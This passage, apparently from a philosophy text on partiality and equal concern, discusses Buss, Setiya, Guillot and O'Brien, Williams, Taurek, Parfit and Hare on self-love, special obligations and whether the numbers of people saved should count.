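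People who think they may put their own families first can still feel uneasy about doing so. *Why Me?* (Buss 2024) discusses the film *Quo Vadis, Aida?*, about the 1995 Srebrenica massacre. Aida, a translator for the United Nations troops, begs the officers to hide her husband and sons while thousands of others wait outside. Buss thinks that Aida does nothing impermissible, but that she herself, in Aida's place, would feel shame when she met the eyes of those other people. She attributes this shame to an ideal of human solidarity that goes beyond what we can demand of one another. If she is right, people may hold themselves to an ideal close to equal concern, even though they don't wrong strangers by falling short of it.

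### Setiya on self-love

The simplest justification for caring more about yourself than about others is that you are you. Kieran Setiya rejects it in "Selfish Reasons" (2015), which *Self Matters* (Guillot and O'Brien 2023) sets out and criticises. Suppose that you and nine other people take part in a drug trial. Nine of you get a placebo, and one gets a drug that turns out to be very likely to cause paralysis. You feel sorry for that person, and then you learn that it is you and feel dread. Setiya agrees that we react this way but asks what could justify it. He argues that thinking of yourself as "I" means thinking of someone you know about in a special way, without inference or testimony, as you know what you believe or how your limbs are arranged. He doesn't think that knowing about someone in this way is a reason to care more about her.

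His answer is that you love yourself. He thinks that a person's humanity is enough to make it rational to love her, and that love of anyone, including yourself, is a *disproportionate* concern, stronger than the concern we must have for strangers. So a man who dreads being paralysed and a mother who would take her son's place in the trial are partial in the same rational way.

This account supports self-referential altruism better than Broad's does, because it does not have to treat your relation to yourself or your child as a special source of reasons. It gives egoism very little support, since whatever makes it rational to love yourself makes it equally rational to love the stranger. But it also counts against treating step 4 as a requirement. Setiya can agree that your pain is no more important than the stranger's and still deny that you must care about both equally.

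Guillot and O'Brien reply that Setiya's account leaves out what is peculiar about the dread. They think you are related to yourself as the one who acts, not only as someone you know well. Setiya had considered this and thought it made your welfare matter only as a means to getting things done. They answer that you don't normally use yourself as a tool. A woman might use one hand to push her other, paralysed hand across a keyboard, but when she types in the ordinary way she isn't using herself as an instrument. They add that she could not be wholly indifferent to her own state and still be an agent. This may show that anyone who acts must care about herself to some extent, but not that she must care about herself more than about her son. Plenty of parents, on hearing the result of the trial, would rather it had been them.

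### Partiality justified by its results

An impartialist can allow parents to favour their own children by arguing, as Sidgwick did, that people usually do the most good by looking mainly after those close to them. This defence relies on facts that Broad listed, namely that our power to help, our sympathy and our knowledge of what other people need are all limited. On this view, special obligations are real but derive from the obligation to do as much good as possible. Singer's point about relief organisations weakens the defence, because the easier it is to help a distant refugee, the less likely it is that we do the most good by concentrating on the people around us.

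Critics also think that this gives the wrong reason for partiality. According to Broad, common sense holds that a father has special duties to his children simply because he is their father. Williams gave the best-known example. A man can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Suppose he saves her after reflecting that she is his wife *and* that in situations like this it is permissible to save one's wife. Williams said this man has "one thought too many", since his wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough.

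The impartialist can reply that the justification need not cross the husband's mind. If you gave a friend a birthday present to increase the general happiness, and she found out, she would be hurt. So even someone who wants to increase the general happiness has good reason to become a person who gives presents out of affection. This answers the complaint about the husband's thoughts, but not the complaint about what justifies his act. Suppose researchers found that children did slightly better when strangers raised them. If a mother's special duty to her son came only from its good results, it would disappear once such an arrangement was available, and most mothers would not accept that.

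Impartialists make the same kind of complaint about other theories. *Virtue Ethics and the Interests of Others* (LeBar, 1999) discusses theories in the ancient Greek tradition on which all your reasons come from your interest in living a good life. Thomas Hurka objects that such a theory forbids you to harm others because doing so would make *your* life worse, which is "the wrong ultimate reason". If that objection is fair, the mother may fairly object to an account of her duty to her son that never mentions that he is her son. The impartialist could answer that evolution or Broad's wars would have given her the conviction that this matters whether or not it was true. That is a reason to trust the conviction less, but it does not show that equal concern is required. The case for equal concern still depends on the disputed claim that benevolence is self-evident.

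### Whether anyone suffers the total

Someone who cares equally about everybody still has to decide whether it is worse for several people to suffer than for one. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), John Taurek imagined having a drug that six dying people needed. One of them, David, needed all of it to survive, and each of the other five needed only a fifth. Taurek thought that if he knew and liked David, he could give him all of it. If all six were strangers, he would toss a coin.

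Taurek argued that when someone says it is worse for five to die than for one, we should ask for whom it is worse. It is not worse for David, the one who would die if the five were saved, and each of the five would lose only one life, as he would. In Taurek's view, suffering does not add up either, because nobody suffers the total. Many people with a slight headache do not amount to one person with a migraine. He admitted that he would save five valuable objects from a fire instead of one, but said that he cares about people differently, for what each person stands to lose, as it matters to that person.

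Taurek also argued that if David owned the drug, he would not have to give it up to save the five, so somebody else may give it to David. Parfit replied in "Innumerate Ethics" (1978) that a person may be allowed to favour himself in ways that a third party may not. You might be permitted to save your own arm instead of a stranger's life, but a doctor who could save only your arm or the stranger's life should save the stranger.

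Parfit also denied that counting numbers means treating people like objects. He thought that if we give equal weight to saving each person, we ought to save more people: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Taurek could answer that tossing a coin gives each person equal weight too. But suppose you would toss a coin to decide whether to save Ann or Ben, and then you find Carl beside Ben, where you could save them both. If you still toss the coin, Carl's presence has made no difference to what you do, and he can complain that you have given his life no weight. Scanlon makes an argument of this kind. It supports saving the greater number without assuming that anyone suffers the combined total.

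A defender of totals can also point out that nobody feels all the pain in his own life at once. A man who had a migraine on Monday and another on Thursday never felt both together, but we readily believe that his week was worse than if he had had only one. Taurek could reply that both migraines were bad for the same man. The Greek theories that LeBar discusses also hold that a good life is good for the person who lives it, so nobody can add such goods across people. Korsgaard doubts that we can add them for a similar reason.

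### From goodwill to numbers

Caspar Hare tries to reach conclusions about numbers without assuming that totals matter. In *The Limits of Kindness* (2013), he starts from minimal goodwill, which is wanting particular other people to be better off when everything else is equal, and asks what coherent preferences would then require. One way to reach a conclusion about numbers is already familiar from the trapped miners, where you did not know who was in which tunnel. Suppose, similarly, that the labels have come off the patients' charts, so that any of Taurek's six might be the one who needs the whole dose:

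| What you do | Each patient's chance of living |
|---|---|
| Treat the one who needs it all | 1 in 6 |
| Toss a coin | 1 in 2 |
| Treat the five | 5 in 6 |

As with the miners, goodwill towards any one of the six favours treating the five. Treating the five also gives all six an equal chance, as Taurek's coin toss was meant to do, and that chance is better than the one the coin toss would give them.

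This argument does not apply when you know that David is the one who needs the whole dose, because treating the five then gives him no chance. Hare has another argument that does not depend on ignorance. A person could have been slightly different and still have been the same person. So we can imagine a long series of situations, each barely different from the one before, that begins with one person suffering and ends with somebody else suffering a little less. At each step, goodwill towards the person concerned favours the slightly better situation. If your preferences are coherent, you should then prefer the end to the beginning. Hare concludes that it is irrational to attach great importance to the boundaries between people. A critic can reply that small steps sometimes add up to a large difference, as when plucking single hairs eventually makes a man bald, and that the steps here have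 replaced one person with another.

You can care about each of the six without caring about the sum of their suffering, or care about the sum without caring much about any of them. If you only wanted less suffering in the world, a painless death for the man on the station floor would serve as well as an ambulance. The later followers of Mozi seem to have felt both kinds of concern. *Human Value in the Later Mohist Texts* (Kim, 2025) discusses a passage that defines benevolence as loving individuals, in contrast to loving a horse for its usefulness. Yet Kim thinks other passages allow people to suspend their love for an innocent person when this would bring the world a greater benefit.

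Suppose the one dose could either end the man's agony or, diluted, cure a slight headache for each of six thousand other people. If his agony is five thousand times as bad as one headache, the sum favours curing the headaches. If none of the 6,001 people knew who had the kidney stone, that would also be the better bet for each, since a one-in-6,001 chance of the agony is slightly less bad than a nearly certain headache. Harsanyi's impartial observer would choose this way. But you do know who has it, because he is lying in front of you, and nobody with a headache has a complaint nearly as strong as his. If you give him the dose, you may be giving everyone equal weight and still rejecting step 5.
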